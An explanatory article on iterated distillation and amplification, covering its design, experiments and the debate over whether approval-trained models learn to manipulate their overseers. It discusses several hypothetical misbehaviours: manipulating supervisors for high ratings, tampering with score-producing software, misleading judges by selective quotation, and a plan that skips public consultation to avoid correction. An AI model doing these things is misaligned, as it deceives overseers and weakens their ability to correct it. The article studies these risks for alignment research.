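# Iterated distillation and amplification, and the risk that it trains a system to manipulate people

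## The problem the method was meant to solve

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), or iterated amplification, is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that no person could check unaided. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it between 2016 and 2018, partly while at OpenAI. In each round, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the current model, and a new model learns to produce this team's answers more quickly. The new model then replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hoped the models would become far more capable than the person while still trying to do what the person wanted.

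People supervise every round, so the models learn a good deal about people, and some researchers worry that a capable model could use that knowledge to manipulate its supervisors. Christiano put people in that role because, for many important tasks, nobody knows how to tell a learning system whether it is doing well.

### Where the training signal comes from

A training signal is the information used to evaluate a machine-learning system's outputs and adjust the system to improve them. It may be the correct label for a photograph or a reward for winning a game. Technical work usually takes this signal for granted, but somebody has to produce it, as OpenAI noted in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). A system that learns from the wrong signal can end up doing something unintended or dangerous.

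*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal can come from. For some tasks, a short program can supply it, for example by counting the score in a game or checking that a list of numbers is in order. Most useful tasks have no such test, so a person supplies the signal, either by demonstrating the task (such as labelling images or steering a robot by remote control) or by judging the system's attempts. In the second case, the system learns to predict the person's judgments and to act in ways that get good ones.

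That leaves the tasks that Christiano and colleagues called "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these jobs or take in enough of the situation to judge whether a machine is doing them well. Several years of economic growth figures would provide some evidence about an economic policy, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years will learn very slowly. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for these tasks.

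Developers often train a system on something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. Such proxies are subject to Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Christiano and colleagues used user satisfaction as their example. Long-term benefit to society is very hard to measure, so a developer who wants it might train a system on user ratings, which are easy to collect. The ratings may track the benefit fairly well until the system is trained to raise them. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and repeats whatever earned reward, strengthens any behaviour that raises the ratings. The system can earn the same reward by serving people better or by keeping up false appearances and manipulating people into giving high ratings.

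This was a thought experiment, presented without measurements. Steven Byrnes, who rejects IDA, repeats the argument in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), using a comparison from the researcher Abram Demski. A system that seeks a high score has reason to tamper with the software that produces the score, or to manipulate the person if a person gives it.

### Safe imitation and capable optimisation

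One response is to have the system copy people instead of training it on scores. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), her summary of Christiano's scheme, Ajeya Cotra described the drawbacks of copying. She imagined training a system to be a good personal assistant and arranged the available techniques along a spectrum.

At the broad end, the system gets an occasional reward based on how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions, and it may use any means to earn more. Alternatively, it tries to infer people's deepest long-term values from their behaviour, perhaps with an elaborate model of human psychology, and acts on them. Systems like this can find strategies no person has thought of. But nobody can write down an objective that captures everything people care about, so in practice the system pursues a proxy. Cotra warned that even if the proxy is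 almost right, the outcome that scores best on it could be disastrous.

At the narrow end, the system mimics an expert, infers only the expert's near-term goals, or gets frequent rewards for how reasonable each choice looks. This keeps it within the range of known human behaviour. Cotra thought the risk was much smaller there, though not zero. But a system that does what an expert would have done will not do much better than the expert, except by being faster and cheaper to copy.

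The spectrum is blurrier than it looks, as an exchange under Cotra's post brought out. One reader asked whether a system that earns reward for reasonable-looking choices might engineer situations in which such choices come easily, like the villain who stages a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. The reply suggested rewarding each step by how much it improves things. If V(s) is how good a person judges situation s to be, a step from s₀ to s₁ earns V(s₁) − V(s₀). Another objection followed at once. Add these rewards over a whole sequence of steps and everything in the middle cancels:

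(V(s₁) − V(s₀)) + (V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + … + (V(sₙ) − V(sₙ₋₁)) = V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

Because the starting point is fixed, a system that maximises the total also maximises how good the final situation looks to a person, which is the broad objective again. The defence was that the time horizon should be short, and that people should judge actions they understand instead of judging baffling actions by their visible results. That seems a fair answer, but it makes narrowness a matter of degree, and it depends on the judge understanding what the system does.

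Christiano thought that settling for narrow systems and accepting their limited capability would not last. As Chi Nguyen explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), he wanted safe systems to do a task about as well and as efficiently as any unsafe system someone else might build, because otherwise competition would push people towards the unsafe one. This leads to Cotra's version of the problem, which is how anyone could build a system that is both aligned and far more capable than the best people if the only systems anyone can align are narrow copies of people.

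IDA is meant to avoid the trade-off by keeping the training narrow and changing what the model copies. The model learns from a person helped by many copies of the previous model, and that team can do more than the person alone. Each round therefore provides a slightly better example, and nobody has to specify an outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues described the goal as implicit in how the person breaks up a question and combines the partial answers, and the model is supposed to learn the goal and the competence at the same time. But they suspected that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the team's behaviour and train the model to maximise it. That reintroduces a score and at least some of the trouble with proxies.

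### Alignment, corrigibility and manipulation

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this intent alignment, including in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill, so an aligned system can still make bad mistakes. Commenting on Nguyen's explainer, Christiano said that IDA "isn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes" and is meant to avoid only catastrophes that a system causes on purpose.

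He admitted that the definition was imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and the training objective does not determine what the machine is trying to do. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but that does not mean people try to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, a system that learned from human approval may or may not be trying to get approval.

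The overseer is whoever supplies the training signal. In Cotra's description, this is one person in the first round, and that person working with copies of the latest model in later rounds. Christiano thought this teamwork was essential because a person without help could not understand what an advanced system was doing at all.

Christiano also wanted the system to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it cooperates with the people in charge, is honest with them, follows their instructions and helps them notice and correct mistakes, including mistakes in how they built it. The term is older and has often meant something narrower, such as a machine letting people switch it off, but in *Corrigibility* (2017) he used it as broadly as he could. An assistant that quietly takes decisions away from its employer because it expects the employer to end up better off may mean well, but it is not corrigible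 in this sense.

Manipulating an overseer is the opposite of what a corrigible system does. Manipulation means changing a person's judgement or choice by exploiting flaws in their reasoning instead of informing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on awareness, describing manipulation as influence that the target does not fully notice or understand.

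The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* illustrates the difference between honest persuasion and manipulation with two characters, Tonya and Irving. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He persuades her honestly if he shows her good evidence for his option and she changes her mind after thinking it over, but he manipulates her if he makes her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice. A mistake is different from both. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The employer gets the wrong fruit but has not been manipulated.

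Some cases are harder to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to choose one. Philosophers disagree about when such a choice becomes manipulative. A model that reports its findings to an overseer makes similar choices in every report, because it has to put something first and leave something out.

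Akbulut and colleagues count only deliberate influence as manipulation, but it is no easier to say what a model does deliberately than what it is trying to do. It may be more useful to ask why a trained system's answer takes the form it does. If training favoured that form because it exploits a weakness in the overseer's reasoning, the danger is much the same whether or not the model has intentions.

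### The proposal and the dispute

Christiano was writing about the amplification step by October 2016. His essay on corrigibility followed in June 2017, and *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* related the scheme to DeepMind's Go-playing program that October. His paper with Shlegeris and Amodei appeared in October 2018, as did OpenAI's announcement. That autumn the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, began republishing the essays as a series. By then the scheme had a prominent critic in Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the forum's index of posts on *Iterated Amplification* lists his long challenge from May 2018.

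Christiano presented IDA as a research programme, not a finished solution. OpenAI had tried it only on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. A hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiments could not test whether IDA trains a system to manipulate people. When a forum reader later asked whether iterated amplification was still being pursued as an alignment paradigm, Christiano said he still found it a plausible way to train superhuman systems. He added that it was not fully worked out and that he now saw limits to how capable its models could become. Byrnes goes further and doubts that such systems would ever be powerful enough to matter much.

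IDA's supporters value the fact that people guide the process at every round. The dispute over manipulation starts there, because a model that learns from people picks up information about how they think and judge. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for caution about any design that relies on a system's representation of people. Christiano found the same knowledge reassuring. He argued in *Corrigibility* that a system needs only a rough picture of its overseer to predict that the overseer does not want to hear lies, and that a system which acts on predicted approval would therefore drop a manipulative plan. Garrabrant and the researcher Rohin Shah later disagreed about how far oversight could be trusted to distinguish a model that uses its knowledge of people to serve them from one that uses it against them.

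A model could manipulate its overseer only if four conditions held. It would need enough information about people to find a weakness in their judgement. Its training signal would have to favour exploiting that weakness over giving an honest answer. Its output would have to get past any filters and reach the human in the overseeing team. Finally, the people and models doing the checking would have to miss the manipulation.

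## How a person and copies of the model answer a hard question

IDA gets its training examples from a team consisting of a person, H, and several copies of the current model, X. Christiano and colleagues wrote this team as Amplify^H(X). In the version they worked out, the team answers a question by delegation:

1. H receives a question, Q.
2. H poses a subquestion, Q₁, whose answer would help with Q.
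3. A copy of X answers it, giving A₁ = X(Q₁).
4. H reads A₁ and poses another subquestion. This repeats until X has answered k of them, where k is a number the developers fix beforehand.
5. H decides on a final answer, A, in the light of everything the copies reported.

The record of the session is the sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). H asks the subquestions one at a time, so a later one can build on an earlier answer. For example, if Q is "Where does a card end up after twelve identical shuffles?", H can ask where it is after six, and then where a card starting from that position would be after six more.

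Each copy of X answers its subquestion without splitting it further. When X can answer a hard subquestion, it is because it learned in earlier rounds from teams that had split similar questions. The big tree of questions and subquestions that people usually picture in IDA is therefore spread over many rounds of training, and each session covers only one layer.

H does not have to read all the material. If the question is about the risks in a hundred-page design document, H can read a few passages and ask the copies about the rest. This is how the method is supposed to handle tasks too large for one person, and it also means that H relies on the copies to learn what most of the document contains.

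### Comparing two transit systems

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the method with a choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. People may judge such designs badly, and real results take about ten years to come in, so H splits the question, and the parts split again:

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which routes and groups of people does each design serve well or badly?
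  - How many people would use it, and could it carry them?
  - How fast and how reliable would it be?
- Which design costs more in total?
  - What would construction cost, judging by comparable projects?
  - What would maintenance cost over the years?
  - What would the city lose in other ways, such as damage to the landscape or disruption during building?
  - How much should costs today count against costs in the distant future?
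- What could go wrong with each design?

Many of these are questions of fact, but combining the answers requires H to make value judgements. To decide which design is more useful, someone must weigh a quicker trip for commuters against a night bus for hospital cleaners. The comparison of present and future costs depends partly on facts, namely interest rates and what else the money could earn, and partly on how much the city cares about its future residents. At the top level, H weighs usefulness against cost and decides which risks are acceptable.

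The factual answers still shape the value judgements. H cannot give weight to the hospital cleaners if the copy that listed the affected groups left them out. X is also meant to help combine the answers eventually, and H would then rely on the copies for advice about what matters as well as for facts.

### The ideal version, and why it needs a budget

If the rounds went on forever and each new model copied its team perfectly, the model would approach an ideal called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes it with a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but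 admitted that it had plenty of problems.

Nobody could run this procedure, because it would take infinitely many copies of the same person, and time would have to stop for each copy while the copies below it worked out their answers.

Readers of the post also asked how the process could finish. If Hugh passes every question to the machine, so does every copy of Hugh, and nobody does any work. One reader proposed that Hugh answer whatever he can himself and split up only the questions that are too complicated. To prove a theorem, for instance, he might ask for proofs of three smaller results that together imply it. A copy stuck on one of those could do the same or report that it had made no progress.

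Even so, the definition may not pick out a single system. Suppose Hugh passes the question he received to the machine and repeats its answer. Any answer then satisfies the definition, because each only repeats the other. One reader imagined the machine returning a "universal answer" that brainwashes Hugh into giving that same answer. This too would be a consistent HCH. Christiano agreed that when questions can lead back to themselves there is a whole class of solutions, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

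A budget removes the circularity. Give each question a number of hours, n. The person who receives it spends at least one hour on it and divides what is left among the subquestions:

n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ ≤ n − 1

Someone with one hour has no time to pass on and must answer alone. Someone with two hours can consult only people with one hour, and so on. Because every answer depends on answers with smaller budgets, how H responds to each possible set of subanswers determines exactly one result for each question and budget. Ought, a research organisation that tested this kind of teamwork with human participants, built such a rule into its Mosaic app. As described in Ought's December 2018 progress report, every question in the app came with a time budget that participants could use themselves or pass on to subquestions.

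With a budget, the brainwashing answer can no longer sustain itself, because a person working alone would have to produce it first. But a misleading answer can still enter near the bottom and be passed upwards if the people above believe it.

Estimates of what a finite tree could achieve are mostly guesswork. One reader asked Christiano about a ten-level tree in which each person has one day and can ask the level below ten questions. That comes to 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ days of work, or roughly three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that nobody in the tree would have time to become fluent in calculus.

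### Why a team might do better than one copy

Christiano and colleagues identified IDA's key assumption as being that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy of X. This is weaker than assuming that the ideal tree is brilliant. They thought it likely because organisations of people often outperform individuals, and a team of copies should be easier to run than an organisation. The team can be very inefficient, since ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one still provide an example worth learning from. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that people would struggle to do in parallel. Nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting interests, because developers train every copy solely to solve the problem it receives.

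The point about office politics is weaker here than the others. It holds if the copies are trying to answer the question, but the worry about manipulation is that they may have learned to do something else. Whether a group of cooperative members stays cooperative is a separate question that depends partly on how training works.

Splitting a question also gives errors more places to enter. Say that H needs ten subanswers, that each is right 98 per cent of the time, and that mistakes occur independently. The chance that all ten are right is

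0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so a set of very reliable copies leaves H with at least one false answer nearly one time in five. If each of the ten rests in turn on ten more answers of the same quality, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At that point a single copy guessing at the whole question might do better, and the key assumption would fail.

The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* suggests asking several copies the same question and taking the majority answer. With three copies per subquestion and independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong only about 0.12 per cent of the time, and all ten answers would be right about 98.8 per cent of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote helps much less. Small errors also matter less for some questions than this arithmetic implies. For example, a small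 error in a maintenance estimate will rarely change which transit system is the better buy.

### Tests with people

Researchers don't need machine learning to test whether people can usefully split hard questions, and Ought set out to run such a test. It called the idea factored cognition. In its July 2018 update, Ought described the aim as answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for people "who don't know the big picture."

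In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants saw one small piece of a problem at a time, usually for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so it finished only a few. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" so far.

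A second set of trials did not use a tree. People worked on mathematical programming puzzles in relay, each for ten minutes, and left notes for the next person. They solved four of the 40 puzzles in 281 attempts. This result is hard to interpret because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, even with unlimited time. Ought regarded both sets of trials as practice in running such experiments.

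Ought (2020) then tried a task that was easier to score. It tested whether a group could tell a good argument from a bad one when each member saw a single step, rather than asking the group to produce an answer. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who had not read the review each estimated how likely one step was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed. The experiment included 49 of these arguments and 2,722 judgements.

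With no argument to look at, the judges did no better than chance. With full arguments that included subclaims, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, using the scoring thresholds that Ought chose afterwards because they worked best. That is 69 per cent accuracy, against 65 per cent for shorter arguments without subclaims, but the study could not establish that the difference was real. Other reasonable thresholds brought accuracy on the full arguments down to 59 or 55 per cent, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

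The false claims that passed are the most relevant results for manipulation. One was that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer did call the characters "kids" and "slumming brats", as the supporting quotations showed, but meant immature people in their twenties. Ought put the problem in terms of probability. The claim S looks likely given only a quotation q, with P(S | q) above 0.6, but unlikely given the whole text t as well, with P(S | q, t) below 0.1. The evidence against the claim is scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the experts could not fit it into a 200-character rebuttal. At one typical threshold, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. Selective quotation often misled the judges, although nobody had tried to manipulate them in any other way.

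Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two. They worked from the lower-level summaries, so they could supervise without having read the book. Collecting the same kind of training data from people who read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

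About 5 per cent of the summaries of whole books matched the quality of human ones, and many left out important details or lost the wider context. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir, from a version trained only to imitate the human examples, he "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, with no explanation of who she is. The experiment is the closest of these to IDA, since models helped people to supervise the summarising of books they had not read in full. But summarising is unusually well suited to this approach, because the pieces of the task are all alike and neither the people nor the model had to work out which questions to ask.

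### Language models that delegate to other models

By 2023, language models could do much of the answering, so people could concentrate on how to split the task. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), an Ought project on questions about scientific papers, people looked for the failing step in a chain of model calls and repaired it, for example by splitting it further or giving it more context.

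More recent systems let the model do the splitting as well. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text outside the model and let the model write short programs to search it, cut it up and send the pieces to other model calls. At depth 0 the model can write programs but cannot delegate. At depth 1 it can delegate to ordinary model calls, and at greater depths those helpers can delegate too. The table gives scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as its helper, and for Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. One task required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, and the other required answering questions about a large body of computer code.

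| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Without any of these tools, both models scored 0.1 on comparing pairs. Much of the gain therefore came from being able to write programs, and delegation added to it. Delegation helped GPT-5 a lot on a task that splits neatly into thousands of small comparisons. Qwen3-Coder got worse at the code questions with every extra level of delegation. Zhang and colleagues traced its trouble with deeper levels to programming mistakes, which its helpers also made, so failures spread through the tree. In this working system, errors compounded as they did in the earlier arithmetic.

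In a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent of the problems alone and 50.6 per cent when it could delegate. With delegation, its score on chess problems rose from 36.6 to 93.0, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. When the researchers added hints on how to break up the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 and the mathematics score to 32.0. These results suggest that the benefit of delegating depends heavily on how the question is split, which in IDA is H's job, at least at first.

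A mathematical result also suggests that delegation can help. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) studies a model that can hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself, which starts with an empty memory and returns only its result. If each copy has working memory of size S(n) for a problem of size n, the system can solve any problem that takes up to exp(O(S(n))) steps of computation, a limit that grows exponentially with the memory. An ordinary model that keeps all its work in one place would need exponentially more memory for the same problems. The proof shows what such a system could compute if every copy did its part correctly, which trained models may not do.

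The process saves memory by discarding the steps used to solve each subtask. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes it as a stack. A call puts a new subtask on top, the model reads only that top item, and the finished subtask's answer goes back to the item below. The copy that asked never sees the steps that led to the answer. In Wu and colleagues' book project, by contrast, a person could trace an odd statement in the final summary back through the tree to the passage it came from.

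No person took part in the delegation in these 2025 and 2026 systems. They are good evidence that models can do better by working in teams of models, which supports part of IDA's key assumption for some tasks. They don't test what happens when a person has to rely on the answers, or when a model writes an answer to please that person.

### Skills that resist splitting

People can do some tasks well but can't break them into pieces. The researcher Wei Dai gave the example of translation, which Christiano took up in *Universality and security amplification*. Someone who has seen many French sentences alongside their English versions develops an intuition for how to translate them. The only way to use that intuition may be to read a whole sentence and see what comes to mind. If several translators each read only part of the sentence, they can't use the intuition, even though each of them has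 it.

H could read the whole sentence and translate it, but some tasks are too large for that, and developers may deliberately limit how much H sees to protect H from harmful inputs. In those cases, Christiano proposed to keep splitting the task and accept worse translations. After enough rounds, the system might be unable to translate French at all and could only suggest a dictionary. He called the person in such a scheme an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to something like the billion most common questions.

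He thought this might be acceptable if the overseer was still universal, in the sense that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily good at reasoning. Such a group could learn French again from books or by asking people who speak it. He left open whether any set of simple questions and answers is rich enough for that, or whether the group would get stuck at some level. Relying on outside sources also brings back some risk, since the group has to decide which of them to trust.

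Noticing manipulation may be a skill of this kind. People can often sense that a report is slanted before they can say which sentence is at fault, because the slant lies in what the writer put first and what the writer left out. Ought's judges saw only a claim and a few quotations, and they missed this sort of slant.

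## How the next model is trained, and whether good intentions survive each round

A person with ten copies of a model may answer a question better than one copy could, but the team is slower and costs more to run. If each copy were itself a team of ten, and so on for six levels, one answer would take about a million calls to the original model. IDA avoids this by training a new model to give the team's answer in one step, a process called distillation.

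Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, writes the procedure as a loop:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Here A is the model, which Christiano and colleagues call X, and the arrow means the result on the right replaces the old A. The model starts out random, so its first answers are useless. H ignores them and works alone, so the first round only teaches the model to copy H. H is the same person in every round, and only the assistants change.

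One reader of Cotra's post calculated how many people's work the model could do if H consulted two copies each round and every copy were perfect. If the current model does the work of p people, H and the two copies together do the work of 1 + 2p. Starting from p = 0, the model does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people after n rounds, which is 1,023 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. Each round requires only H and copies of the latest model.

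### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Cotra explained IDA by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. A search procedure uses these probabilities to explore how the game might continue, and finds better moves than the network would alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices, and the next search uses the improved network. This repeats until the network can learn nothing more about how a search would change its probabilities. The search corresponds to amplification, and retraining the network corresponds to distillation.

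Unlike AlphaGo Zero, IDA has no ready-made score to learn from. The rules of Go determine who won, and AlphaGo Zero's network also learns to predict the winner, so a bad habit in the search eventually makes it lose games. OpenAI wrote when announcing IDA that AlphaGo Zero's kind of training reinforces a signal that already exists, while iterated amplification has to build one.

Yudkowsky thought this difference was serious. He imagined a Go network that has no access to the score but finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. A developer could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, let it run on from there, and repeat the process. If the original network would not have become a master by running forever, this process won't produce a master either, and no check outside the loop will show that improvement has stopped. Christiano agreed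 that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't see that as a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

### Copying the team or earning its approval

The loop does not specify how the new model learns from the team. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguishes two versions. In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the answer the team would have given, and training penalises it more the further its answer is from the team's. With unlimited data, computing power and model size, this leads to HCH, the endless tree of people consulting one another.

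In approval-based amplification, the model answers, the team scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The ideal limit is then a different tree from HCH, with people alternating with models. The newest model is trained to get the approval of H, who is advised by an older model, which was trained to get the approval of H advised by a still older one, and so on. Because HCH contains only people, one can examine whether it is safe by asking how those people would behave. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about the approval tree, which also contains models trained to get high scores.

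Approval is attractive in practice because people often recognise good ideas they would never have had. A model trained for approval can produce an argument that nobody on the team would have written, whereas a model trained to imitate them can't. But the argument may only sound brilliant, and the model can gain approval by fooling the team. The difference between approval and imitation shrinks if H writes down an answer before seeing the model's and scores the model by how close it comes. In that case, the limit is again HCH.

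### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the imitative version. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. H answered a sample of questions with X's help, and the system recorded every decision H made.
2. A second model, H′, learned to predict those decisions, meaning which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give.
3. H′ took H's place and worked with X on many more questions.
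4. X learned to predict the answers that H′ and X had produced together.

H′ saves human labour. The team has to answer far more questions than a person could work through, but H′ only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers, which takes fewer examples. H′ needs fresh examples throughout training because X's answers keep improving, and H reacts differently to sensible answers than to nonsense.

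The five tasks were small puzzles about a set of facts. H and H′ never saw all the facts at once, but X did. H could look up single facts and always got the correct answer.

| Task | What X had to find | How H split the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after k identical shuffles | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | Ask for the values of the other variables | 6,000 |
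| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to the group that contains a given point | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Ask for the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

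Permutation powering shows the method most clearly. Write σ(x) for the place where one shuffle sends item x, and σᵏ(x) for its place after k shuffles. H used two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose a shuffle sends 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1. To find σ⁴(1), which is where 1 ends up after four shuffles, H asks X for σ²(1), gets 6, then asks for σ²(6) and gets 8. H can do this without knowing how to do four shuffles, as long as X can do two. At the start of training X can't do even two, but H can work out two or three by looking up single shuffles, so X learns those first. H can then use X's answers to work out four to seven shuffles, and X learns those too. Later rounds extend X's range to 15, 31 and finally 63 shuffles.

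Each task began at size 8 and grew towards 64, increasing whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the team's answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on correct answers. IDA learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than this ordinary training. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while IDA needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H.

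In exchange for this saving, the system used about twice as much computation per question. It called X and H′ between three and ten times each to produce one training example, then trained on that example about ten times, so producing the examples took about as much computation as learning from them.

X was always a little less accurate than the team it copied. The team was slightly less accurate on a question than X was on the easier questions one level down, because the team needed several of X's answers to be right. In these puzzles, the losses in accuracy were small enough that learning continued through all the levels.

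H was a hand-written program, so neither H′, which learned to predict it, nor X could have learned anything about human judgement. If H were a real person, H′ would have to predict how that person reacts to each answer and what persuades them to stop asking. Christiano and colleagues expected this to take far more data and possibly a good language model. Their experiment does show that the loop can be stable without an outside score when every question splits cleanly into simpler ones.

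### The safety argument as an induction

The case for IDA's safety resembles a mathematical proof by induction, where one shows that something holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The argument has three premises:

- H is aligned.
- If the current model is aligned, the team of H and its copies is aligned.
- If the team is aligned, the model that learns from it is aligned.

If all three hold, every model in the sequence is aligned, however capable it becomes. Cotra wrote that the two preservation premises seemed necessary but might not be enough. The argument is appealing partly because the overseer is never far behind the model it trains. Christiano contrasted this with trying to give a very powerful system good motives all at once.

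In September 2018 the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked what "aligned" would have to mean for iterated distillation and amplification to work. A model may behave well only because it is weak or hasn't found certain plans, and that doesn't assure us that a stronger successor will behave well. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of a system that doesn't care how much energy it uses, and whose consumption starts at one watt and rises tenfold with each improvement. Nobody would notice a problem for several rounds, but after ten the system would be using ten gigawatts.

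Christiano confirmed to Armstrong that he meant a stronger definition, under which an aligned model must avoid bad actions and also judge its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the model after it. This definition carries over from round to round. H must also meet a much higher standard, because H now has to be a sound judge of systems that will be judges themselves. Armstrong suspected that any property that carried over easily from one model to the next would either be too narrow to ensure safety or already include everything people wanted from a safe AI, in which case the induction would add nothing.

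Yudkowsky had less trouble with the premise about H. He was willing to call Christiano "reasonably aligned" and thought a civilisation of exact copies of Christiano could do nice things. He objected to the other two premises.

### Whether aligned parts make an aligned team

A group can do something that none of its members understands. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine decent people carrying out a huge computation by hand, each changing a symbol when the rules require it. None of them knows what the computation is for, so their decency doesn't affect the outcome. He feared that IDA would produce a group like this. Christiano had once told him that the full tree might consist of people who each work for one day and route questions to one another, while nobody sees the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces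 fluent Chinese by following instructions he doesn't understand.

Yudkowsky's test case was a technique for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. In this example, the workers start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn some algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky argued that if enough of them could somehow invent the technique and use it, they would be running a program they didn't understand, and they couldn't tell whether it was being used for good or evil.

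Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, systems become misaligned because a particular process makes them so. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that a group of well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation together. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can split up thinking, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Ought began such experiments that year, but they were too small to resolve the disagreement.

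Christiano also gave an example that counts against the premise. H asks one copy, "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. H then asks another copy which behaviour is best according to those values. The questions sound harmless and the copies may answer honestly, but the result is a plan to maximise a fixed guess about what the user wants, which gives no reason to leave room for correction. In the transit example, a team working this way might recommend skipping the public consultation, since residents could change their minds and delay the plan that scores best on their earlier preferences.

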